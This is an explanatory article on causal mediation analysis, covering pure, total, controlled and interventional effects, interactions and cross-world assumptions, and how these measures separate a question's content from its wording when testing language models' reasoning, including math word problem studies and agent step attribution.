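# Total, direct and indirect effects of a question on a language model's answer, and what they show about reasoning failures

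## Total, direct and indirect effects: what the terms mean

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method that splits the total effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that does not. The method comes from epidemiology, where researchers ask, for example, whether a drug works directly or through some other change in the patient. Since about 2020, researchers have also applied it to language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word.

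One of these applications concerns reasoning. Suppose a language model is asked "What is 50 times 20?" and answers "1000". The answer is correct but doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have used the two numbers and the operation, or it may have learned in training which answer usually follows that familiar wording. A high score on a test made of such questions doesn't show this either. Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, warn that a model can reach high accuracy by learning patterns in how its training data presents questions, and may then fail on new, more realistic ones.

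Their study separates two aspects of a question. The content, or deep structure, is the numbers, operations and meaning that determine the correct answer. The surface, or surface structure, is how the question is put, including its wording, names, order and format. Changing the surface should not change the answer. For example, "How much is 20 multiplied by 50?" has the same content as the original question but a different surface. Word order can belong to either. "50 is What times 20?" contains exactly the same words as the original, but the new order changes the content, and the answer becomes 2.5. The clumsy reordering "is What 50 times 20?" changes only the surface, so the answer is still 1000.

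Earlier studies mostly changed only the surface of a problem, by renaming the people or things in it or swapping blocks of computer code. When performance fell, researchers took this as a sign that models rely on surface patterns. Han and colleagues reply that this conclusion does not follow, because a model can lack robustness to changes in wording and still respond to the content. Telling whether it does requires measuring the influence of the surface and the content separately.

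### Interventions, potential outcomes and mediators

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, after which the other parts can change in response. Here the experimenter replaces the question "What is 50 times 20?" with "How much is 10 multiplied by 50?" and keeps the model the same. The original question is input 0 and the new one is input 1.

A potential outcome is the result that would follow from a particular input. Y(0) is the model's output for the original question, and Y(1) is its output for the new one. The causal effect of changing the question is a comparison of the two, most simply Y(1) − Y(0). This subtraction requires Y to be a number, and a convenient choice is the probability that the model gives to the answer "1000".

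In medicine, a doctor can observe at most one of the two outcomes in this comparison for a given patient at a given time, because the patient either takes the drug or does not. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, place this "fundamental problem of causal inference" at the centre of the field. The problem largely does not arise with language models. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that an experimenter can run the same model on the same text under any intervention and observe every result.

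In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may be a direct cause of the second. The classic graph for mediation has three variables: an input, a mediator and an output. One arrow runs from the input straight to the output. The other two run from the input to the mediator and from the mediator to the output, so the input can also affect the output by changing the mediator.

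*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) illustrates the graph with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The drug is the input, aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the output.

For the multiplication question, Han and colleagues make the surface the mediator. Replacing the question changes its wording, which may affect the answer; this is the indirect route. They treat the route through the question's content as direct. "Direct" only means "not through the mediator", so a different mediator would divide the effect differently, and the direct part need not be the desirable one. Content and surface are both hidden aspects of a text, and an experimenter can edit only the text, so neither can be changed separately.

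### The nested counterfactual

To measure the two routes separately, we have to consider what the output would be if they carried different inputs. Y(a, M(b)) is the output under input a when the mediator is set to the value it would have had under input b. This is a nested counterfactual, because one counterfactual, M(b), is inside another. If a and b are the same, the expression reduces to the ordinary output, so Y(1, M(1)) = Y(1).

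With two inputs there are four combinations. The probabilities in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Combination | Content | Wording | Question | Probability of "1000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M(0)) | original | original | What is 50 times 20? | 0.95 |
| Y(1, M(0)) | new | original | What is 50 times 10? | 0.15 |
| Y(0, M(1)) | original | new | How much is 20 multiplied by 50? | 0.75 |
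| Y(1, M(1)) | new | new | How much is 10 multiplied by 50? | 0.05 |

The first and last rows are ordinary potential outcomes. The middle rows mix the two inputs. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, call such a combination "cross-world" because it joins what would happen in one world to what would happen in another. They note that no one can observe it in a real-world experiment. Pearl explains why in the drug example. We can learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment only by treating that patient, who is then no longer untreated.

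The mixed versions in the table are only approximations, even though they look easy to write for a short arithmetic question. Numerals are part of the wording, so replacing "20" with "10" changes the surface a little as well as the content.

### Five effects from four combinations

Each effect below is the difference between two rows of the table. E stands for the average over a set of questions, which may contain only one.

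**Total effect.** TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The total effect is the whole change in the output when the input changes and the mediator changes in response. In the example, the probability of "1000" falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so the total effect is −0.90.

**Pure direct effect**, also called the natural direct effect. PDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The content changes while the wording stays as it was in the original question. The effect is 0.15 − 0.95 = −0.80.

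**Total direct effect.** TDE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(1))]

The content changes in the same way, but both questions now have the new wording. The effect is 0.05 − 0.75 = −0.70.

**Pure indirect effect.** PIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The content stays the same, and only the wording changes, to what it would have been under the new question. The effect is 0.75 − 0.95 = −0.20.

**Total indirect effect.** TIE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

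Both sides of the comparison use the new content, and the wording changes from old to new. The effect is 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10.

A pure direct or indirect effect is measured with the other route held at its original value, and a total direct or indirect effect with the other route held at its new value. In the example, the two direct effects differ by 0.10, as do the two indirect effects. This difference is the interaction, the extra effect that appears only when the input and mediator change together. Because of the interaction, only some pairs of direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

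The difference can be much larger. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. Suppose recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, and aspirin alone does nothing. The pure direct effect of the drug is 0, because it compares drug with no drug while the patient has no aspirin, as would be the case without treatment. The total direct effect is 1, because it makes the same comparison while the patient has aspirin. Both figures are correct, but they measure the drug's effect under different conditions, so a report of "the direct effect" is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

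### Holding the mediator at a chosen value

A further quantity needs no nested counterfactual. The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at a value m that the experimenter picks:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the input while keeping the mediator at m for everyone. For arithmetic, an experimenter might phrase every question as "Calculate the product of … and …" and change only the numbers. For Pearl's patient, a doctor could prescribe aspirin both with and without the drug, and the drug's benefit would appear even though the pure direct effect is 0.

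The controlled direct effect depends on m, the value at which the mediator is held. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, observe that a mediator with k levels therefore gives k controlled direct effects, whereas the pure direct effect is one number. Pearl shows that, in a simple graph without hidden common causes, the pure direct effect is an average of the controlled ones, weighted by how often the mediator takes each value under input 0. For questions, measuring the controlled effect means giving every question the same wording, while measuring the pure effect means keeping each question's original wording.

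Pearl gives the controlled and natural effects different purposes. The controlled effect is useful for setting a policy, such as a fixed dose of aspirin for all patients. The natural effect is useful for working out how much of an observed improvement came from the drug and how much from the aspirin that patients took on their own. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the indirect route, but the direct route has no variable that could be held fixed to block it, so there is no controlled indirect effect.

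"Natural indirect effect" has two meanings in the literature. Pearl uses it for the pure indirect effect, as do Vig and colleagues, who follow him, while Chen and Lin use it for the total indirect effect. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* avoids the confusion with the longer names "pure natural direct effect" and "total natural indirect effect". With the invented numbers above, the natural indirect effect would be −0.20 in Pearl's usage and −0.10 in Chen and Lin's.

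### Where the method came from and how it reached language models

The definitions go back to Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). Epidemiologists at the time usually estimated a direct effect by adjusting for the intermediate variable. Robins and Greenland showed that this can bias the result, and that even a randomized crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate the idea with a trial that helps smokers to quit, asking what fraction of the reduction in heart attacks comes by a route other than lower blood pressure. Robins and Greenland used the pure direct effect to measure this part of the benefit and the total indirect effect to measure the rest.

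Pearl adopted their definition of the direct effect and renamed it "natural". He also defined indirect effects in a way that works for nonlinear systems, where the effect of one variable can depend on the level of another. Older work on direct effects had used linear models, in which the controlled and pure direct effects are the same, so nobody had needed to distinguish them. The distinctions matter for language models because they are nonlinear.

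Vig and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2020 with a study of gender bias, mainly in versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured the change in the relative probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They treated single neurons and other internal components as the mediators. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) applied the same analysis to grammar and found that models use similar sets of neurons to match verbs to subjects when sentences have similar structures.

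When the mediator is inside the network, an experimenter can actually run the cross-world combination by recording a component's activation, the numerical value it takes during a run, and inserting it into another run. Researchers call this activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) describes an example with three runs. In the first, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and in the second, "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information that separates the two cases. If the Colosseum prompt is input 0 and the Eiffel Tower prompt is input 1, the third run gives Y(0, M(1)), and its difference from the ordinary Colosseum run is the pure indirect effect.

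The direction of copying determines which indirect effect is measured. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the original input is the treatment (input 1) and the changed input is the baseline (input 0), inserting an activation from the changed input into a run on the original gives the total indirect effect. Copying the other way gives the pure indirect effect. The paper reports that the first procedure is the usual default for ranking a model's components by importance.

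## When the direct and indirect effects add up to the total

The total effect compares the original question with the fully edited one, which are two of the four combinations of content and wording. We can split it into a direct and an indirect part by using either of the other two combinations, where only the content or only the wording is edited, as an intermediate case. Subtracting the nested counterfactual for that case and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but writes it as the sum of two differences.

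If the stopping point is Y(0, M(1)), the wording changes first and the content second:

TE = (E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(1))]) + (E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))])

TE = total direct effect + pure indirect effect

If the stopping point is Y(1, M(0)), the content changes first and the wording second:

TE = (E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]) + (E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))])

TE = pure direct effect + total indirect effect

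Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, trace both splits to Robins and Greenland's 1992 paper. Each split pairs a pure effect with a total one because the two routes change in turn. Changing the first route while the second is still at its old value gives the pure effect, and then changing the second with the first at its new value gives the total one.

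This example uses the same four multiplication questions as before, but the output is now the probability that the model answers "500", the correct answer to the new question, "How much is 10 multiplied by 50?" The probabilities are again invented.

| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original content (50 × 20) | 0 | 0.1 |
| New content (50 × 10) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

All the effects follow from these four numbers.

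| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.9 − 0 | 0.9 |
| Pure direct | 0.5 − 0 | 0.5 |
| Total direct | 0.9 − 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Pure indirect | 0.1 − 0 | 0.1 |
| Total indirect | 0.9 − 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 0 | 0.3 |

The two splits, 0.8 + 0.1 and 0.5 + 0.4, both add up to the total effect of 0.9. The wording's share of that total is 11% in the first split and 44% in the second, even though the model and the questions are the same.

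Pearl also expresses the total as the indirect effect of an edit minus the direct effect of the reverse edit. Changing the new content back to the original while keeping the new wording changes the probability by 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Subtracting this from the indirect effect gives the total, 0.1 − (−0.8) = 0.9. The total direct effect is therefore the pure direct effect of the reverse edit with its sign changed. An experimenter who edits questions in both directions can check for an interaction by comparing the two direct effects.

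### The interaction

Adding the two pure effects gives 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is 0.3 less than the total. Adding the two "total" effects gives 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is 0.3 more than the total. This difference is the interaction. The new wording raises the probability of "500" by 0.1 with the old content and by 0.4 with the new content. The sum of the pure effects leaves out this extra 0.3, and the sum of the "total" effects counts it twice.

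The total effect can also come entirely from an interaction. In Pearl's example, the drug works only with aspirin, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient recovers.

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed reporting the interaction as a component of its own:

TE = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + mediated interaction

In this example, the sum is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9. The interaction is called "mediated" because it arises only if the input changes the mediator. VanderWeele later split the pure direct effect too, into a controlled direct effect at a chosen reference value of the mediator and a "reference interaction". *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas for this four-way split and notes that the reference interaction is zero for any individual whose mediator already has the reference value under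 the original input. For a single question, the four-way split therefore reduces to the three-way split if the reference is the mediator's value under the original wording.

Researchers who want only two components have to include the interaction in one of them. They usually add it to the indirect effect, which gives the split 0.5 + 0.4, because the interaction would be zero if the input didn't affect the mediator. This is a convention, since the interaction would also be zero if the input affected the answer only through the mediator. Researchers can avoid the choice by reporting all three numbers.

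In a linear model there is nothing to assign. Suppose A is 0 for the old content and 1 for the new, and M is 0 for the old wording and 1 for the new. The probabilities in the example then fit the equation

Y = 0.5A + 0.1M + 0.3AM

The last term is the interaction. Without it, Y would be 0.6 for the fully edited question, both direct effects would be 0.5, and both indirect effects would be 0.1. Either direct effect plus either indirect effect would then equal the total. This requires only that the two influences add, and the most familiar case is a linear model without a product term.

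Whether the direct and indirect effects add up to the total depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a content edit and a wording edit each multiply the odds of some answer by 9, and together multiply them by 81. Neither edit changes the factor by which the other multiplies the odds. But if the answer starts at a probability of 0.5, each edit alone raises it to 0.9, and both together raise it to only about 0.99. The pure effects are 0.4 each, the total effect is 0.49 and the interaction is −0.31. A language model converts internal scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function, so an interaction measured in probabilities may come from that conversion and be weak evidence of how the model combines content with wording.

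Whether the effects add up also depends on the output we choose. For the answer "1000", the pure effects in the earlier example were −0.80 and −0.20. Their sum is −1.00 and the total effect was −0.90, so the interaction was only 0.10. If we compare probabilities by division, the effects multiply instead of adding, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) points out. The content edit cut the probability of "1000" to about 16% of its original value, and the wording edit then cut it to a third of that, leaving about 5% of the original.

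### Why the sum is not evidence

The two exact splits hold whatever the middle value is, because (0.9 − x) + (x − 0) = 0.9 for any x. Suppose the experimenter puts the original content into the new wording badly, so that the question becomes ambiguous and the model answers "500" with probability 0.25 instead of 0.1. The measured pure indirect effect is then 0.25 and the measured total direct effect is 0.65. Both are wrong, but they still sum to 0.9. An exact sum therefore cannot show that an experimenter has separated content from wording.

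When a researcher measures the total effect and one component, then gets the other component by subtraction, the two components add up to the total by definition, whatever the experiment finds. Han and colleagues, for example, get their approximate direct effect by subtracting one rate of changed answers from another.

Mahale (2026) describes making this mistake in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. Mahale measures how much each step contributes to the decision of an AI agent, a system that reaches decisions through a series of model calls, searches and uses of software tools. To measure a step's total effect, Mahale redraws its action and lets the later steps respond. For the direct effect, the later steps stay fixed at what they did in the original run. The mediated effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, so it corresponds to the total indirect effect. An earlier version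 of the paper reported, as a check, that the components added up to the total to within 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷. Mahale removed the figure because it measured only the rounding error of computer subtraction.

The replacement test could have failed. Mahale built a small artificial agent, or "planted chain", in which the size of the effect along every route is known in advance. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later tool call copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values, so the retrieval step affects it both directly and through the tool call. Two other steps do not affect the outcome.

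In the original run, the retrieval and the tool call both give 1, and the outcome is 1. Redrawing the retrieval gives 0 half the time. If the tool call is free to copy the new value, the outcome is then 0, so the average outcome falls to 0.5 and the total effect is −0.5. If the tool call stays fixed at 1, the outcome is 0.5 whenever the retrieval is 0, so the average is 0.75 and the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 is the mediated effect. It is half of the total, which matches the weight Mahale gave the tool call when building the chain. Mahale also derived each total and direct effect by hand, and the program's estimates matched these values to within sampling error. This is evidence that the estimators work, because the hand-derived values don't depend on them.

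### When effects cancel

The same chain shows that the total effect can be zero even when the direct effect is not. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval. If Mahale changes the retrieval in such a run but keeps the tool call's random number fixed, the tool call changes in the opposite direction. The outcome stays at 0.5, so the total effect is exactly zero, although the direct effect has a size of 0.25. Mahale found 18 such runs in a set of 300, and the total effect was zero in all of them. The effects cancel exactly because the two routes have equal weight, and they did not do so at any other weight Mahale tried.

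Routes with opposite signs also make percentages meaningless. In another version of the chain, the retrieval has a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The mediated share is then 4/3. A ranking by this share would put the retrieval above a step whose whole influence is mediated, since that step scores 1. Mahale acknowledges that statisticians described this problem decades ago, excludes the share as undefined when the direct effect has the opposite sign to the total or is larger than it, and reports the number of exclusions next to the result.

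Effects can also cancel across questions. Suppose a model is asked whether two numbers are both even or both odd, and it always answers correctly. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, adding 1 to the first number raises the answer by 1 on some questions and lowers it by 1 on others.

| First number | Second number | Original answer | Answer after the edit | Signed change | Did it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
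| even | even | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| even | odd | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| odd | even | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| odd | odd | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If the four cases are equally common, the average signed change is 0, but the change rate (the share of edited questions on which the answer differs from the original) is 1. A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that the first number has no effect on the model's answer, even though the model responds to it perfectly.

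### Counting changed answers

The change rate avoids this cancellation, but direct and indirect change rates do not generally add up to the total. "Did the answer change?" is a kind of distance, which is 0 if two answers are the same and 1 if they differ. A direct journey is never longer than a journey with a stop, so

change from start to end ≤ change from start to middle + change from middle to end

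Suppose an effect is scored 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. A model answers "1000" to the original question, "900" after a change of wording and "500" after a further change of content. Each step changes the answer, so the steps sum to 2. The total effect is 1, because it compares only the first and last answers. If the last answer were "1000" again, the steps would still sum to 2 and the total would be 0.

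The inequality also holds for averages over many questions. If the wording step changes 30% of answers and the content step changes 60%, the total change rate could be anything from 30% to 90%. It reaches 90% only if no answer changes at both steps. So even with perfect measurements of both steps, an experimenter should expect the two rates not to add up to the total, and cannot in general find one rate by subtracting the other from the total.

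One way to restore an exact sum is to score each answer 1 if it is still "1000" and 0 otherwise. For the sequence "1000", "900", "500", the score goes from 1 to 0 and stays there, so the steps are −1 and 0, which sum to the total of −1. But this score misses the change from "900" to "500", so a study has to choose between a score whose steps add up to the total and one that registers every change.

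### What researchers must assume about people

So far we have assumed that we can look up the value of the nested counterfactual, Y(1, M(0)). Researchers can't do this in a medical study, so they have to estimate its average from groups. Cinelli and colleagues stress that the assumptions behind such estimates are inherently untestable and require knowledge of the subject.

Consistency requires that a patient who has input a and mediator value m shows the outcome Y(a, m), so that we can use observed outcomes to learn about potential ones. Positivity requires that the necessary combinations of input and mediator value actually occur. For example, if some untreated patients take aspirin, some treated patients must take it too, or we have no data on treated patients who take aspirin.

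Sequential ignorability rules out hidden common causes through two conditions. First, among patients with the same recorded background, the treatment must be unrelated to how their aspirin use and recovery would respond to it. Second, among patients with the same recorded background and treatment, aspirin use must be unrelated to how they would recover with or without aspirin. Randomizing the treatment guarantees the first condition but not the second, because the patients choose whether to take aspirin.

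Natural effects need a further assumption, cross-world independence. The outcome a patient would have under one treatment with the mediator at m must be unrelated to the mediator value the same patient would have under the other treatment. If all of these assumptions hold, the missing average follows from Pearl's mediation formula:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 0)

The formula weights the average outcome of treated patients at each level of the mediator by how common that level is among untreated patients. Suppose that 20% of untreated patients take aspirin, and that treated patients recover in 90% of cases with aspirin and 40% without. The estimate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. If 30% of untreated patients recover, the pure direct effect is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

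Without cross-world independence, the same data give only a range for the pure direct effect. James Robins and Thomas Richardson derived bounds in 2010 for the case where treatment, mediator and outcome each take two values. With the numbers above, the average of Y(1, M(0)) could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, so the pure direct effect could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. Data from more patients would not narrow the range. In *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, Andrews and Didelez (2020) recommend reporting such bounds where possible, because they show how much a conclusion depends on the assumption.

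Andrews and Didelez also show how the assumption can fail when everything else looks sound. They imagine a study of knee replacement, with walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. A gene damages natural knees and so slows people who have not had surgery. After surgery the joint is artificial, so the gene no longer affects walking speed, but it worsens scarring from the operation, which lowers quality of life. Neither group on its own therefore contains a common cause of walking speed and quality of life. However, the nested counterfactual combines quality of life after surgery with walking speed without it, and the gene affects both.

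An ordinary trial would not expose the problem. Robins and colleagues explain that a trial with four groups, in which researchers assign both the treatment and the mediator at random, can check a controlled direct effect. To check a natural effect, researchers would have to observe a patient's mediator without treatment, then treat the same patient while setting the mediator to the recorded value. That requires a crossover trial in which the first stage does not affect the second, which is rarely possible. This difficulty is the main objection to natural effects. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) reports that critics have long found cross-world assumptions "empirically unverifiable and conceptually opaque".

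### Interventional and separable effects

One response is to estimate a different quantity, the interventional effect, which replaces a person's own mediator value with a random draw from people who have the same background and the chosen treatment. In the aspirin example, a patient's dose is drawn from the doses of similar untreated patients, rather than set to what that patient would have taken without the drug. Researchers can estimate this effect without assuming how a person's outcome under one treatment relates to their mediator value under the other. In their original form, interventional direct and indirect effects did not add up to the total effect. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2016), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, adapted them so that they do, and extended them to several mediators.

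Because of the random draw, interventional effects can fail a criterion that Chen and Lin use to judge indirect effects. The criterion, from the statistician Caleb Miles, requires an indirect effect to be zero if no individual has a complete route from the input through the mediator to the output. Suppose 100 questions are edited. In 50 of them the edit changes the wording, but the model's answers to these questions don't depend on wording. In the other 50 the edit leaves the wording alone, although a change would have altered the answer. The edit therefore has no indirect effect on any question. The interventional effect, however, is calculated by assigning changed or unchanged wording at random, in the proportions that the edits produced. Half of the 50 sensitive questions then receive changed wording, so 25 answers change and the interventional indirect effect is 25%.

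The separable effects approach instead divides the treatment into components. Robins and colleagues apply it to the trial that helps smokers to quit, in which blood pressure is the mediator. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes cause heart attacks without affecting blood pressure. A smoker of nicotine-free cigarettes would have the blood pressure of a non-smoker and the other damage of a smoker. This is the combination in Y(1, M(0)), but here it could occur in a real person in one world. The same mediation formula estimates the outcome, and a trial can check the estimate once nicotine-free cigarettes exist.

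*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) gives this division of the treatment as one way to get an indirect effect that meets Miles's criterion. Chen and Lin add that the division must hold for every individual, so that nicotine never acts directly on anyone's heart and the other toxins never change anyone's blood pressure. A future trial could confirm only that such effects are absent on average, and if that is all that holds, the separable indirect effect can also fail the criterion. Chen and Lin therefore regard the natural indirect effect as the basic definition, and see a trade-off between testable assumptions and effects that can be interpreted as mediation.

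Editing a question is much like changing the cigarette. "What is 50 times 10?" has the new content without the new wording, as the nicotine-free cigarette has the toxins without the nicotine. The comparison is only approximate because the numerals are part of both the content and the wording.

### Rerunning a program

Researchers can routinely run the crossover trial on a language model, as in activation patching, though it is rarely possible in medicine. If each run starts afresh and the model's parameters stay the same, the first run doesn't affect the second. The experimenter can therefore observe Y(1, M(0)) for each question without relying on the mediation formula or assuming cross-world independence. The experimenter can also measure the interaction for each question, whereas a medical study could at best estimate its average.

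This works only if the runs differ in nothing except the intended change. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs may also differ by chance. In Mahale's chain, the first step has no influence on anything. But if every step after the edited one draws new random numbers, changing the first step has the same measured total effect as changing the retrieval, because the retrieval comes later and is redrawn too. Reusing the original random numbers brings the first step's measured effect to exactly zero.

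Reusing random numbers is harder when the two runs involve different text, because the same number can select different words from two sets of probabilities. In a simulation by Mahale with a 32-word vocabulary and moderately different probabilities, using the same random number in both runs produced the same word 41% of the time. Maximal coupling, a method that takes both sets of probabilities into account, reached 82%, the highest rate possible for probabilities that far apart.

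Turning off random choice does not fully solve the problem. Mahale cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at "temperature zero". At this setting, the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or word fragment). The runs produced 80 different texts, which all shared the same first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd. They diverged because the server's calculations varied slightly with the number of other requests it was processing. With software that removes this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical. Mahale recommends rerunning the unedited case to measure how much results vary on their own, and reporting no effect smaller than that variation.

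Setting the mediator is still a problem even with perfect repetition. An experimenter can copy an internal activation or a model's written reasoning exactly into another run, but not a question's wording. The combination of a changed input and an old mediator value may also be one that the system would hardly ever produce. When Mahale changed the retrieval and held the tool call at its old value, the agent would have chosen that value itself in only about 10% of cases. Averaging this figure with the one for cases where the redrawn retrieval happened to stay the same gives about 50%, however reliable the tool call is. Mahale therefore reports the two figures separately and, when the figure for changed steps is low, treats the mediated effect as a bound instead of a precise estimate.

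## Separating the effect of numbers and wording in math word problems

An experimenter can measure direct effects by rerunning a model, but must still find edits that change only one part of a question. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, found such edits for math word problems, which are short stories that end in an arithmetic question. Their results concern models released between 2019 and 2023. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, later applied the method to natural language inference. They believe the 2022 study was the first to use causal effects to measure how a model responds to relevant and irrelevant changes.

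Earlier work had given reasons to suspect both the wording and the numbers. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, deleted the question from each test problem, leaving only the story. The best program still gave the expected answer to 77.7% of the problems in the MAWPS collection and 64.4% of those in ASDiv-A, so it must have been relying on patterns in the stories.

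In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number occurred in the training data of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They compared the model's accuracy on multiplication problems whose first number was in the most common 10% with its accuracy on problems whose first number was in the rarest 10%. With at least two solved examples in the prompt, accuracy was 71 to 78 percentage points higher for the common numbers. For addition, the difference was 15 to 17 points. Common numbers may also be easier to multiply, as 10 is, so this comparison alone doesn't show that familiarity caused the difference.

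### The causal graph

Stolfo and colleagues divide a problem into a template and its operands, the numbers that fill the template's blanks. In one of their examples, Mark has 12 trees in his backyard and plants 13 more, and the question is how many he will then have. The study's causal graph has six variables:

| Variable | Meaning | In the tree problem |
|---|---|---|
| T | template | the text with two blanks |
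| O | operations | addition |
| S | irrelevant wording | Mark, trees, the backyard, the phrasing |
| N | operands | 12 and 13 |
| G | true result | 25 |
| R | the model's answer | whatever the model predicts |

The template determines both the operations and the irrelevant wording. The operations and the operands together determine the true result. In the part of the graph that represents correct reasoning, the operations and operands affect the model's answer only through that result. This part follows a simple account of how a person might solve the problem, in which they work out from the text that it calls for addition and then add 12 and 13. Stolfo and colleagues use this account only as a standard of comparison and do not claim that people really think this way.

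The other paths in the graph bypass the true result. The arrow from N to R represents a direct effect of the numbers on the answer, as when a model tends to answer "24" if a problem contains a 12. The arrow from S to R represents a direct effect of the story or its phrasing. The operations can also affect the answer directly, for example if a model tends to give large answers when a problem involves multiplication.

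The true result is therefore the mediator, and the direct effects are the unwanted ones. This reverses the earlier multiplication example, where the surface was the mediator and the content acted directly. The true result is an unusual mediator because the model never receives it. An arrow from G to R means only that the model's answer changes when the correct answer does, and does not show what happens inside the model.

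### Four edits to the tree problem

Each effect in the study comes from comparing the model's output before and after one kind of edit. Here are the four kinds, applied to Mark's trees:

| What changes | Edited problem | True result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operands only | Mark has 11 trees and plants 14 more | 25 | direct effect of the operands |
| Operands and result | Mark has 30 trees and plants 13 more | 43 | total effect of the operands |
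| Story only | A library has 12 books and buys 13 more | 25 | direct effect of the wording |
| Story and operation | An orchard has 12 rows of 13 trees | 156 | total effect of the template |

Replacing 12 and 13 with 11 and 14 leaves the sum at 25. This change can't affect the model's answer through the true result, so if the answer changes, the numbers must have affected it directly. Replacing 12 with 30 raises the sum to 43. The answer should now change, but the model may be responding to the new sum, the unfamiliar number or both. The total effect includes both influences.

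In symbols, P is the model's probability distribution over possible answers before the edit, P′ is the distribution after it, and δ is a measure of how far the two differ. The effects of the operands are

TCE(N on R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new operands drawn from all those allowed

DCE(N → R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new operands drawn only from those that give the same true result

The experiments measured the total causal effect (TCE) using only operand changes that altered the result. Rozanova and colleagues point out that the calculation is the same for the TCE and the direct causal effect (DCE), and only the choice of problem pairs differs.

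To split the effect of replacing 12 with 30 exactly into direct and indirect parts, we would need the nested counterfactual in which Mark has 30 trees, plants 13 more and the true result is still 25, which is impossible. The study therefore measures the direct effect on other edits that keep the result at 25, such as changing 12 and 13 to 11 and 14, and doesn't claim that a direct and an indirect part sum to the total. Because the two sets of pairs are separate samples, the direct effect can be larger than the total, as it was for one model that Rozanova and colleagues tested. Using the same pairs would not make the parts add up either, since change rates are related only by an inequality.

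### Why the operation has no measurement of its own

The table has no row in which only the operation changes, because an experimenter can't turn addition into multiplication without altering the text. Some changes come close, such as one from Patel and colleagues. In their problem, Jack has 8 pens and gives 3 to Mary, which leaves him with 5. If Mary gives 3 pens to Jack instead, he has 11. The two sentences use the same words in a different order, so a model could react to the order without understanding who gave what to whom.

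Stolfo and colleagues thought that, ideally, people would rewrite each template with as few changes as possible. Instead, they replaced each template with another from the collection, which usually changed the whole story. In one pair, the first problem asks how many T-shirts are in 6 cases of 17, and the second asks how many tickets 17 friends need for a ride that costs 6 tickets each. Both answers are 102. Another pair keeps the numbers 23 and 6 but changes both the story and the operation. In the first problem, Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles, so Charles has 17. In the second, Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6, which makes 29.

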